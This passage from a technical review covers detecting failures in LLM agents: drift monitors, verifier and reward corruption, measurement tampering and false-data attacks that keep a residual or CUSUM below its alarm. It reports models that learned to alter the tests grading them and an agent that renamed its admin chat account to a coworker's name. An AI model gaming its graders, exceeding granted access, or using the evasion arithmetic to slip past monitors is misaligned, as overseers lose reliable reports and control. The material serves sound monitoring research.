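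The 79% detection rate is hard to interpret. The same detector raised an alarm in only 7% of runs without the controller. But in the published algorithm, the controller does nothing until the first alarm, so it should not affect whether that alarm occurs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which is needed to judge the detection rate.

A larger problem is that the distance between embeddings does not measure the state of the task. Two passages that give different birth years for the same person may have almost identical embeddings, though only one supports the right answer. Conversely, to answer a question about a film's director, the agent may need to move from an article on the film to one on the director's home town, which is a large change of subject.

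In a separate measurement, Or found that the controller kept the agent's state closer to the original question. But an agent that ignored every passage would score perfectly on this measure. In this study, "recovery" means only that the drift score fell below 85% of its alarm threshold, and the results do not include answer accuracy. They support the claim that an agent can adapt to wrong evidence more strongly than the claim that innovation monitoring catches failed tasks.

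### Failures that nobody injected

Injected faults start at a known step but often look different from ordinary mistakes. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided this drawback by using existing records from four benchmarks, covering 39 models. They trained a recurrent network on runs labelled only as successes or failures. After each step, the network estimates the chance that the run will fail, either within a chosen number of steps or eventually.

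The researchers set the alarm limit so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger it. For eventual failure, the results were as follows.

| Benchmark | Failures detected before the last step | False alarms in successful runs | Average share of a failed run left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (agent skills) | 70% | 10% | 56% |
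| TerminalBench (command line) | 88% | 11% | 62% |

In the last column, a missed failure counts as zero. Alarms this early would prevent a lot of wasted work, but some may not be responses to anything the agent did wrong. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the network could have learned which tasks agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues note that they have not measured the network's performance on unseen tasks or agents.

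They also checked 359 of the retail runs against five written rules, such as whether an order's status allowed the agent to change it. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 21 broke at least one rule. A monitor trained on final outcomes learns to treat such runs as healthy, so compliance with procedural rules has to be checked separately.

Because labelled failures are often scarce, Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used only successful runs to define what is normal, as Dubey had done. But their monitor reads the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, just before each action and measures their distance from the average in successful runs. The run's score is the largest distance at any step.

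The test used tau-bench, an earlier version of tau2-bench. Agents built on Llama 3.1 8B failed most of their tasks there even when no faults were injected.

| Basis of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Meaning of the text | 0.551 |
| Verdict of a language model | 0.433 |

Counting steps did surprisingly well. Some of the advantage of activations also came from run length, and adjusting for transcript length reduced their AUROC to 0.679. For failures in which no tool returned an error, when an operator has the least other warning, the AUROC was 0.624, based on 73 failures and 62 successes.

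With a limit that flags 10% of good runs, a quarter of the alarms would be correct if 5% of runs fail, and 6% of the alarms would be correct if 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to choose runs for people to review. They also found that a baseline from one agent is not valid for another, which supports Dubey's result with a different kind of measurement.

Finding the step where a run went wrong is a separate problem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to check a run after each step, while it is still going, and either let the run continue or raise an alarm. The model identified the right step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.4% of safe ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, identified the right step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2%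 of safe ones.

The low false-alarm rate is partly due to the test data. The researchers kept a successful run only if it had no tool errors and a language model judged every step coherent, so the test excluded many of the errors that working agents recover from. One of the four false alarms came when an agent made a mistake in checking its answer and corrected it a step later.

All of the coding failures and most of the mathematics failures in the full dataset were injected, while most of those in web research and similar tasks were natural. The model's score for naming the right step, which combines precision and recall, was 79 for coding, 77 for mathematics and 49 for web research and similar tasks. The tasks also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to injection alone.

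When a failure occurs naturally, it can be unclear which step to label as the error. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 such failures and found a step that made success impossible in only 11%. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal. The convention is to label the step where it gave up as the error, so a rule that always picks the last step was right on 67–96% of failures in three of their test sets. Injected faults do not have this problem, because the researchers know where they put them.

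Dubey applied the statistical monitor unchanged to the AgentForesight data. The monitor ranked failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but detected only 4.8% of them with the alarm threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the error, which left a CUSUM little time to accumulate evidence.

### How close these tests come to self-evaluation

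A run can fail even when the agent evaluates its own progress correctly. If an agent reports that it cannot finish a task and passes it to a person, its progress monitor has worked, but a monitor trained on outcomes should still raise an alarm. We can therefore learn more about false success from some trials than from others.

| Trial | Source of the failures | Connection to self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
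| Dubey, statistical monitor | Mostly injected | Indirect, because it detects unusual behaviour |
| Dubey, exact checks | Mostly the agents' own errors | Direct, because the totals check tests the agent's answer |
| Or | Injected | Slight, because the trial does not score the agent's answers |
| Huang and colleagues | Natural | Indirect, because it includes failures that agents admitted |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Natural | Indirect, because many agents openly handed the task to a person |
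| Zhang and colleagues | Both | Partial, because some injected faults were skipped or misread checks |

In the AgentForesight data, the injected faults include declaring a solution finished too early, skipping verification and misreading the verification result. These are progress-monitor faults in the strict sense. The published scores combine them with wrong calculations and bugs in code, so the scores don't show how well the trained model detects progress-monitor faults alone.

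A direct test of self-evaluation would use only runs in which the agent claims success and measure how well the monitor separates true claims from false ones. Advani's comparison on tau2-bench did this for text classifiers and judges. Only about a third of the failures in that study were false successes, so a high detection rate across all failures could hide a low rate for false successes, the kind that misleads users.

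Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 natural failures from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The typical error appeared less than a fifth of the way through the run. Because the runs were annotated with their failure already known, the model may have flagged contradictions that would have been less obvious at the time. Still, the results suggest that many progress monitors fail even though the evidence they need is already in the record.

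### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the harness can act on it. The simplest response is to try again, but some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt by luck, so Dubey included a control group. For 55 failed runs that the exact checks had flagged, the harness returned to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and continued from there. The control group retried with no new information, while the others also got an instruction.

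| Added instruction | Runs recovered | Extra model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 16% | 14.7 |
| Which check failed, without any values | 45% | 6.4 |
| A general request to check the work | 36% | 5.8 |
| What the check found, with values | 36% | 8.1 |
| Use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

A fifth, adaptive method recovered 21%. After correction for the five comparisons with a fresh attempt (the control), only naming the failed check was clearly better (p = 0.0005). Dubey did not test the instructions against each other, so a general request to check the work may be just as good. The instruction with values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases but recovered no more runs than the general request, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the agent recheck its work.

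Naming the failed check raised the overall success rate across 120 runs from 52% to 73%. By the same calculation, fresh attempts alone would have raised it to about 60%. The exact checks had not flagged any correct runs, so none were harmed. A harness that acted on the statistical monitor's alarms would also have rolled back 11 correct runs, some of which could have failed on the second attempt.

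Retrying does not help when the tool is at fault, because the agent gets the same broken result. In a small test with 25 live runs and five types of injected fault, a retry fixed only abrupt changes of goal, in four of five runs. Removing the fallback tool in Or's trial reduced recovery from 3% to zero. The harness should therefore switch to another source when the fault is in the reading, and ask the agent to check its work when the fault is in the estimate. It has to isolate the fault to choose between these responses, and a single anomaly score is not enough for that.

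In separate tests, Or also removed each of the other two parts of the controller. Recovery rose to 11% without the rollback and to 19% without the control on how strongly new passages affect the state. These increases don't show that the agents did better, because an agent that adapts freely can lower its drift score by accepting the wrong passages, which counts as recovery in this trial.

In the annotator's judgement, rolling back the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied. In 56 others, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These figures may understate how well rollback works when the agent is also given new information, since Dubey's agents recovered more often when the harness told them which check had failed.

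A rollback also doesn't undo changes the agent has made to outside systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name. A harness needs a separate list of outside changes, with a way to reverse each one where possible.

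The remaining option is to stop and hand over the task. In Dubey's live test, the harness ended looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30, which saved work but did not repair them. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for industrial plants, where a safety system takes control if a fixed time limit expires before the agents find a recovery plan that passes a simulated test.

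Stopping safely also depends on what the harness shows the user. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, in which one agent directs the others. In 26 of them, a content filter had shut down the directing agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A user would have seen an ordinary answer with no sign that the run had crashed.

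## Faults that adapt to the detector

Most of the faults researchers injected in these trials would have been the same without a monitor. Over many runs, however, a monitor's output can affect what it later judges. Operators may update its baseline from recent runs, keep only the runs it scores highest, or train the model on its scores. Each of these can unintentionally produce an *adaptive fault*, one that changes in response to the detector.

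### Baselines that follow the fault

A moving baseline, which soon absorbs a constant fault, can also hide one that keeps growing. Suppose an agent repeats a job every night, and each night its tally overcounts by d more records than the night before. On night t the error is dt. If the baseline is the average of the last w nights, the error in the baseline is d(t − (w + 1)/2), and the residual is

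dt − d(t − (w + 1)/2) = d(w + 1)/2.

The night number t cancels out, so the residual stays at 10.5 records when w = 20 and d = 1. After 300 nights the tally is 300 records too high, yet only noise could push the residual past a threshold of 30. Dubey's monitor probably missed slow drift for a similar reason.

A longer window makes the drift easier to see. With 60 nights the residual is 30.5, just over the threshold, but a fault that grows half as fast needs a window of 120. Another option is to lag the baseline by leaving out the latest runs, as *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) does to avoid masking real faults. In the example, skipping the latest 30 nights would raise the residual from 10.5 to 40.5. Both options also make the monitor slower to adapt to a legitimate change.

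Some monitors adjust the alarm threshold instead. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses one that raises its threshold by η(1 − α) after each alarm and lowers it by ηα after each reading without one, where α is the target alarm rate and η sets the speed of adjustment. If the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate equals α whether or not there is a fault.

With α = 10% and η = 0.05, a sudden, permanent fault of 3 standard deviations causes 3/0.05 = 60 extra alarms, after which the alarm rate returns to 10%. A fault that grows by c per reading adds c/η to the rate, so growth of 0.0005 standard deviations per reading raises it only from 10% to 11%, however large the fault becomes. In one simulation, the recent alarm rate reached 26% with a sudden fault of 4 standard deviations, but never exceeded 14% with a slow fault that grew to 8.

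Better tuning cannot solve this completely. Suppose operators accept drift of up to v per run, in either direction, as normal. If a fault raises the readings by 2v per run while normal drift lowers them by v, the readings rise by v per run, which normal drift alone could also cause. Atarmla proves that no detector can then raise an alarm more often than its permitted false-alarm rate, however long it runs. This limit also applies to the e-processes described earlier. The result covers the worst case, so detection may still be possible if normal drift rarely opposes the fault.

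A fixed reference avoids this, but it produces the false alarms that Helm and colleagues found when normal behaviour changed. Suppose a task takes 40 steps on average with a standard deviation of 10, and the monitor raises an alarm above 70. About one in 741 healthy runs triggers it. If a new tool legitimately raises the average to 55 steps, the rate rises to about one in 15.

The operators then have to decide when to set a new reference. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a reset on 1 January 2021 that used data from the previous three months. If a fault has already begun before a reset, it will count as normal afterwards, so someone has to check the reference data first. The balance of records in the migration example needs no reset.

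### Choosing the best of many runs

Selection can favour errors even when the monitor never changes. Suppose 1,000 runs each try to make a program faster, and the harness keeps the one with the largest reported saving. The true savings are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 10. The monitor's estimates add independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation.

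The reported savings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should report about 95.8 milliseconds. For a run that reports R, the expected error is

(R − 50) × 10²/(10² + 10²),

or half its lead over the average. Of the winner's lead of 45.8 milliseconds, 22.9 are therefore error.

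| Number of runs | Reported saving of the winner | True saving of the winner | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 22.9 |

Selection is still worthwhile, since the winner saves 22.9 milliseconds more than an average run. With a perfect monitor, the harness would have kept a run that saves 82.4 milliseconds. The monitor's errors average zero across all 1,000 runs, so an audit of randomly chosen runs would miss the bias, which appears only in the run that the harness keeps.

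The share of the lead that comes from error depends on the variances of the error and the true savings. The share falls to 20% if the error's standard deviation is half that of the true savings, and rises to 80% if it is double that of the true savings.

Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose a fault makes the monitor report 200 milliseconds in one run out of 1,000, whatever the true saving. The chance of at least one such run among 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The harness would then choose such a run, although its true saving is on average no better than a random run's.

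### When the reward itself is wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making outputs with high rewards more likely. If the reward comes from a faulty monitor, training also makes the outputs it wrongly rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

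In their model, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. The agent observes only R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)), where the corruption function C can change the reward differently in each state. Regret is the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment.

Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Under these assumptions, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

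The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and a different corruption function produces the same observations. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it acts the same way in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to 100, so if it earns 90 in one, it earns 10 in the other. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no fixed connection to the true one. The theorem shows that learning needs some assumption about the errors, not that every faulty reward makes learning impossible.

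Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states in which an agent that tries to maximise true reward still has nearly the greatest possible regret. An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other evidence that could contradict an inflated reward.

Feedback from other states can correct this. Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), and further visits won't show which. Now suppose the agent can observe both states' rewards from each state, and sees (0, 1) from both. The true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt.

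In general, suppose corruption depends on where the agent is when it makes an observation, and at most q states are corrupt. An agent that can reach every state can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either

- from at least one state known to be safe, or
- from more than 2q states.

In the second case, at most q observations are wrong and more than q are right, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

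A coding agent's test results from its own workspace are like a state's report about itself. A clean machine that rebuilds the same code provides an outside observation. A common-cause fault, such as a faulty test file that every machine downloads, can still defeat the vote by corrupting more than q of the sources.

When no outside feedback is available, choosing at random among high-reward states can limit the damage from corrupt rewards. In one simulation by Everitt and colleagues, a grid had one square with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and four squares with a true reward of 0.9. A standard learning algorithm observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned an average true reward of 0.009. Agents that chose at random among the high-reward squares observed about the same reward but earned a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good square, they earned between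 0.05 and 0.38, because random choice works well only when good options outnumber corrupt ones.

### Measurement tampering

A vote also fails when all the readings are wrong together. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) covers cases in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. In one of its four datasets, a short program may remove a diamond from a vault, and three readings are meant to show whether the diamond is there. In 40% of the 20,000 untrusted training examples, all three readings correctly show a diamond. In another 10%, all three show a diamond even though it is gone.

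The detector cannot separate these cases by comparing the readings, so it has to learn what real success looks like from a trusted set of 5,000 simpler examples in which the readings always match the truth. The methods that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left room for improvement. The researchers created the false readings by hand instead of training a model to produce them.

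In later studies, models learned to exploit their graders during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that score outputs during training. In one study, eight models could alter the tests that graded them, and two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Researchers also first trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained this behaviour. Two of the six began altering the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. In another study, one model came to exploit the grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

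*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also uses a trusted set to test whether an output comes from the same internal mechanisms as a model's normal behaviour. It compares examples by how they depend on the model's parameters. Like other methods with a fixed reference, it may flag a legitimate new way of solving a task as abnormal.

### How far measured reward and true success separate

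Random errors in a verifier do surprisingly little harm. Let r* be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, ρ⁺ the rate at which the verifier accepts bad outputs, and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects good ones. The expected reward is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*.

The usual training methods compare outputs with each other, so the constant ρ⁺ cancels. J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is the difference in expected reward between a good output and a bad one. If both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6, and training is slower but still goes in the right direction. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), learning stops at J = 0 and performance collapses when J is negative.

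*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) measured the effect of random errors by training a model on programming tasks. The model's best average score was 0.892 when both error rates were 5% and 0.869 when both were 30%. At 50%, where the verdict is random, it was still 0.781. The figures come mostly from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an exact verifier and used it to train models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Without the planted errors, accuracy was 85.6%. In some runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. One word fitted easily into correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Another was associated with a method that gave wrong answers, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

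The verifier's error rate at the start did not predict the outcome. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. When Egashira and colleagues had it accept such answers only on one side of the right one, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more harm, probably because it pushed the model's answers consistently too high or too low.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain rule-based access-control decisions, such as whether an agent may use a tool. A program could calculate exactly which facts mattered to each decision, so the researchers could train the model on a faulty score while also measuring the true score of every explanation. The model's true score started at 0.731.

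| What the training verifier rewarded | Score by that verifier after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right reasons | same as true score | 0.871 (average of two runs) |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Enough reasons to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| A high share of the needed reasons | 0.974 | 0.692 |

The last two verifiers did not penalise irrelevant reasons, and the model learned to add them. The verifier that checked only the decision soon accepted every output, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps.

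Some faulty verifiers did no measurable harm. One was missing a rule from its copy of the policy and scored the explanations far too low. It still ranked them in nearly the right order, and the true score rose to 0.875 in one run and 0.840 in another. A language model used as the verifier also did well, with a final true score of 0.865.

In ten repeat runs with other models and settings, rewarding any sufficient set of reasons always gave a lower true score than exact rewards. The gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller in the repeat runs.

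The strongest counter-evidence is in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a different set (about 105 per task). The original tests accepted many wrong programs and inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the model trained with the other set, and the true difference was unlikely to exceed 0.75 points.

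The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during the 400 training steps, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang interprets this as selection of existing errors rather than learned exploitation. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

The most relevant evidence for self-evaluation comes from training in which a model grades itself. In some studies, the model answers a question several times, and training rewards the answers that match its most common one. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. Self-grading can also help, especially on small sets of problems. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for long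 agent tasks, so the size of the effect in a full agent loop is unknown.

### Why a training signal loses value as evidence

A residual near zero is evidence of success if failed runs rarely produce one. Suppose a check passes 95% of good runs and 5% of bad ones. A pass is then 19 times as likely in a good run as in a bad one, so if half of all runs are good, a pass raises the probability that a run is good from 50% to 95%.

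Training on the check rewards an agent equally for doing better work and for producing failed work that the check accepts. If good runs pass 95% of the time and training raises the pass rate of bad runs to 80%, a pass is only 0.95/0.80 = 1.19 times as likely in a good run as in a bad one. If half the runs are still good, only 54% of passes now come from good runs, even though the check's code has not changed.

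The accuracy measured before training applies only to the outputs the model produced then. For the same reason, the equation for random errors is falsely reassuring when errors are learnable, because it treats ρ⁺ as constant. In some of Egashira and colleagues' runs, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1. That pushes J towards zero, so the model can no longer learn anything from the verifier.

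The loss does not always happen. If a check measures exactly what matters, the agent has no false pass to learn. In Zhang's experiment, the errors existed but did not spread.

### What the remedies cost

Developers can keep one detector out of training, so that no reward depends on it. Arunkumar and colleagues did this with the exact score, which let them see the faulty verifiers' scores rise while the true score fell. The developer has to run a second check and can't use it to correct the model directly. Retraining until this detector stops raising alarms would also select for models that it passes, with the same risk as retrying a task until a faulty check passes. Developers should therefore respond to an alarm by investigating the reward, though even that gives the detector some influence over the next model.

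Fresh checks help against selection and learned errors. In the example with 1,000 runs, a single new measurement of the winner, independent of the first, would average 72.9 milliseconds instead of 95.8.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained models to find a general rule that explained a set of labelled examples. The ordinary verifier also accepted answers that only listed the labels. A stricter verifier tested each answer on a copy of the task with the objects renamed, where a real rule still works but a list does not. When the models trained with the ordinary verifier, the gap between their scores on the two verifiers grew from the middle of training onwards, but it stayed near zero when they trained with the stricter one.

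To use this method, a developer must know which changes should leave a correct answer valid. That is easy for object names but much harder for a market report. Developers must also keep updating their checks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, retraining a language-model judge on known weaknesses cut its average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42, but a new search still found inputs that retrained judges wrongly accepted in 9–31% of cases.

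How well periodic audits against the ground truth work depends on how often the developer can run them. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. Doing so once every 10 steps mostly rescued the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required the exact verifier every second step. In most cases the model still learned to trigger the planted error as well as to reason correctly. The faulty verifier then accepted nearly everything, so its verdicts remained useless as evidence even though the model's answers had improved.

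A deployed agent needs audits too, and these must include runs that passed, because checking only the alarms cannot reveal false success. By the formula given earlier for calibration runs, the developer needs 59 random audits of passed runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass if 5% of passes are false, and 299 if 1% are. At half an hour each, 299 audits take about 150 hours, and the developer has to repeat them after further training.

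Audits before training require far fewer resources. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. The rate was 50% for the verifier that checked only the decision, 21% for the one that accepted any sufficient set of reasons, and 2–4% for versions with one rule missing. This rate, together with whether the verifier scored too high or too low, indicated which verifiers would do harm, but not how much. Zhang used 16 sample solutions per task from the untrained model to predict fairly accurately which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Such audits cannot cover errors that the model first learns to make during training.

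## Faults chosen to pass the detector

An *adversarial fault* is an error chosen so that the detector does not respond. Training and selection can also produce errors that pass a monitor, but only through trial and error, whereas an attacker who knows how the detector works can calculate one in advance. Engineers have studied this problem closely since the discovery of Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged centrifuges by changing their rotation speed. They have worked out which false readings a residual cannot reveal and developed tests that use evidence the attacker did not plan for.

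### False readings that agree with each other

Parity checks miss any error that makes the readings match those of a healthy system in a different state. Random faults rarely do this, but *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker could construct errors that do.

Grid operators use meter readings to estimate the state of the network, mainly the voltage angles at its junctions. In a linear model, the readings are

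z = Hx + e,

where x holds the n state variables, z the m readings and e the meter errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. The operators' software calculates the least-squares estimate

x̂ = (H′WH)⁻¹H′Wz,

in which W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The software then computes the residual z − Hx̂ and raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an attacker picks any vector c and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes

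(H′WH)⁻¹H′W(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the residual becomes

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate has shifted by c, but the residual is unchanged, however large c is. A lower threshold would therefore not help.

In the migration, suppose the harness has three readings that depend on the number of records in the target: a row count, an index entry count, and the storage used, at 2 kilobytes per record. Then H = (1, 1, 2)′. The table omits noise and weights the readings equally.

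| | True readings | Row count falsified | All three falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row count | 9,700 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Index entries | 9,700 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Storage (kB) | 19,400 | 19,400 | 20,000 |
| Estimated records | 9,700 | 9,750 | 10,000 |
| Largest residual | 0 | 250 | 0 |

In the last column, the attacker has added Hc with c = 300. The three readings are wrong but consistent, so the residual is zero. A common-cause fault could do the same by accident, for example if one faulty summary table supplied all three figures.

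The attacker needs to know H and control enough of the readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter's 2011 journal article of the same title proves that a suitable falsification always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters. In the migration, m − n is 2, so controlling all three readings is enough. Controlling two would not be enough, because all three readings depend on the number of records and the unaltered one would not match the other two.

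Power grids are more vulnerable because each reading depends on only a few state variables. In simulations of a grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually put a chosen error into one state variable by falsifying 10 meters. The general guarantee applies only if the attacker controls more than 800 meters.

Liu and colleagues point out that such attacks are hard to carry out. A grid's configuration changes often, and normally only the control centres have the current version. Many meters are in protected places. Experienced operators might also notice that something is wrong, and the linear model is less accurate for large grids.

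### How many falsified sensors a system can tolerate

A falsification stays hidden only if the readings from the untouched sensors are consistent with both the false state and the true one. This gives an exact condition for how many falsified sensors a harness can detect.

Leave out noise and subtract the known effects of the agent's actions. The readings over a window are then Ox + E, where O is the stack of C, CA and so on from the parity relations, and E is nonzero only for the falsified sensors. The attack is undetectable if the same readings could come from another state x′ with no falsification:

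Ox + E = Ox′

If the state cannot be determined after some s sensors are removed, two different states can produce the same readings on the remaining sensors. Falsifying the other s sensors can then make one state look like the other without being detected. To detect any falsification of up to s sensors, the state must therefore stay observable after the removal of any s sensors. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) proves that this condition is also sufficient.

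Correcting the estimate is harder, because the harness must find the true state as well as establish that something is wrong. This is impossible if two explanations fit the same readings, each with up to s falsified sensors:

Ox + E = Ox′ + E′

E and E′ can differ on up to 2s sensors, and the others read the same in both states. Correction therefore requires the state to stay observable after any 2s sensors are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient. By the same arithmetic, Everitt and colleagues' rule for corrupt rewards requires more than 2q sources to outvote q false ones.

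If three sensors each count the stored records directly, the state is still observable after any two are removed. A harness can therefore detect up to two falsified readings but correct only one.

| Readings | Falsified | Sensors disagree? | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, 9,700, 9,700 | 1 | Yes | 9,700 (correct) |
| 10,000, 10,000, 9,700 | 2 | Yes | 10,000 (wrong) |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 3 | No | 10,000 (wrong) |

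The readings alone are not enough to determine whether the majority or the minority is false. Relying on the majority is justified only if there is some other reason to believe that at most one sensor is false. Shoukry and Tabuada note that correction is impossible once an attacker controls half of the sensors, however many there are.

Sensors that measure the state indirectly may tolerate fewer false readings than sensors that measure it directly. *Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2017) defines a system's *security index* δ as the smallest number of sensors an attacker must falsify to avoid detection. The system can detect the attack if fewer than δ sensors are falsified, and correct the readings if fewer than δ/2 are. With seven direct sensors, δ is 7, so a harness can detect up to six false readings and correct up to three. In one of the paper's examples, seven sensors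 have an index of only 5, so the system can detect up to four false readings and correct up to two.

Lee and colleagues simulated three rotating masses joined in a row. Three sensors measured the angle of each mass, and two more measured the difference in angle between neighbours. An attacker who adds the same amount to all three angles leaves both differences unchanged, so the index is 3. The five sensors can therefore correct only one false reading, the same as three direct sensors. The attacker falsified the first angle sensor after two seconds, and the estimator still followed the true state.

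Changing the control rule does not remove the condition. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) shows that if some control rule can stabilise a system despite attacks on its sensors, then the system's state can also be estimated despite those attacks.

Noise lets small falsifications through even when there are enough sensors, but the harness can limit the error they cause. Suppose noise shifts each of three direct readings by at most 5 records. Lee and colleagues' test raises an alarm if any reading differs from the average by more than 5√3, or about 8.7 records. If an attacker falsifies two readings without raising an alarm, the third is within 8.7 records of the average and within 5 of the truth, so the average is at most 13.7 records from the truth.

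In an agent loop, two sources count as separate sensors only if an attacker would have to corrupt them separately.

### Damage below the alarm limit

An attacker can also keep the residual nonzero but too small to cause an alarm. The CUSUM described earlier subtracts an allowance of 2.5 records from each batch's residual. If the target drops an average of 2.5 records per batch, the sum has no upward drift. Over 60 batches, the target would lose 150 records.

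Noise can still push the sum past its limit of 80. Siegmund's approximation gives the average time to an alarm for losses of different sizes.

| Records lost per batch | Average batches to an alarm | Loss over 60 batches without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 738 | 0 |
| 1 | 264 | 60 |
| 2.5 | 84 | 150 |
| 5 | 29 | 300 |

A loss of 2.5 per batch would trigger an alarm before the end of batch 100 in roughly half of the runs. An attacker who wanted a lower risk of an alarm would have to take less per batch.

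In the worst case, the attacker can foresee the noise and adjust the loss in every batch. Each batch raises the CUSUM by at least r − c, where r is the residual and c is the allowance, so the residuals over n batches can total at most h + cn without an alarm, where h is the alarm threshold. For h = 80, c = 2.5 and n = 60, the limit is 230 records. A fixed threshold of 30 on each batch, which has about the same rate of false alarms, would allow 1,800 records over the 60 batches. In both cases, the true loss can differ from these totals by the accumulated noise.

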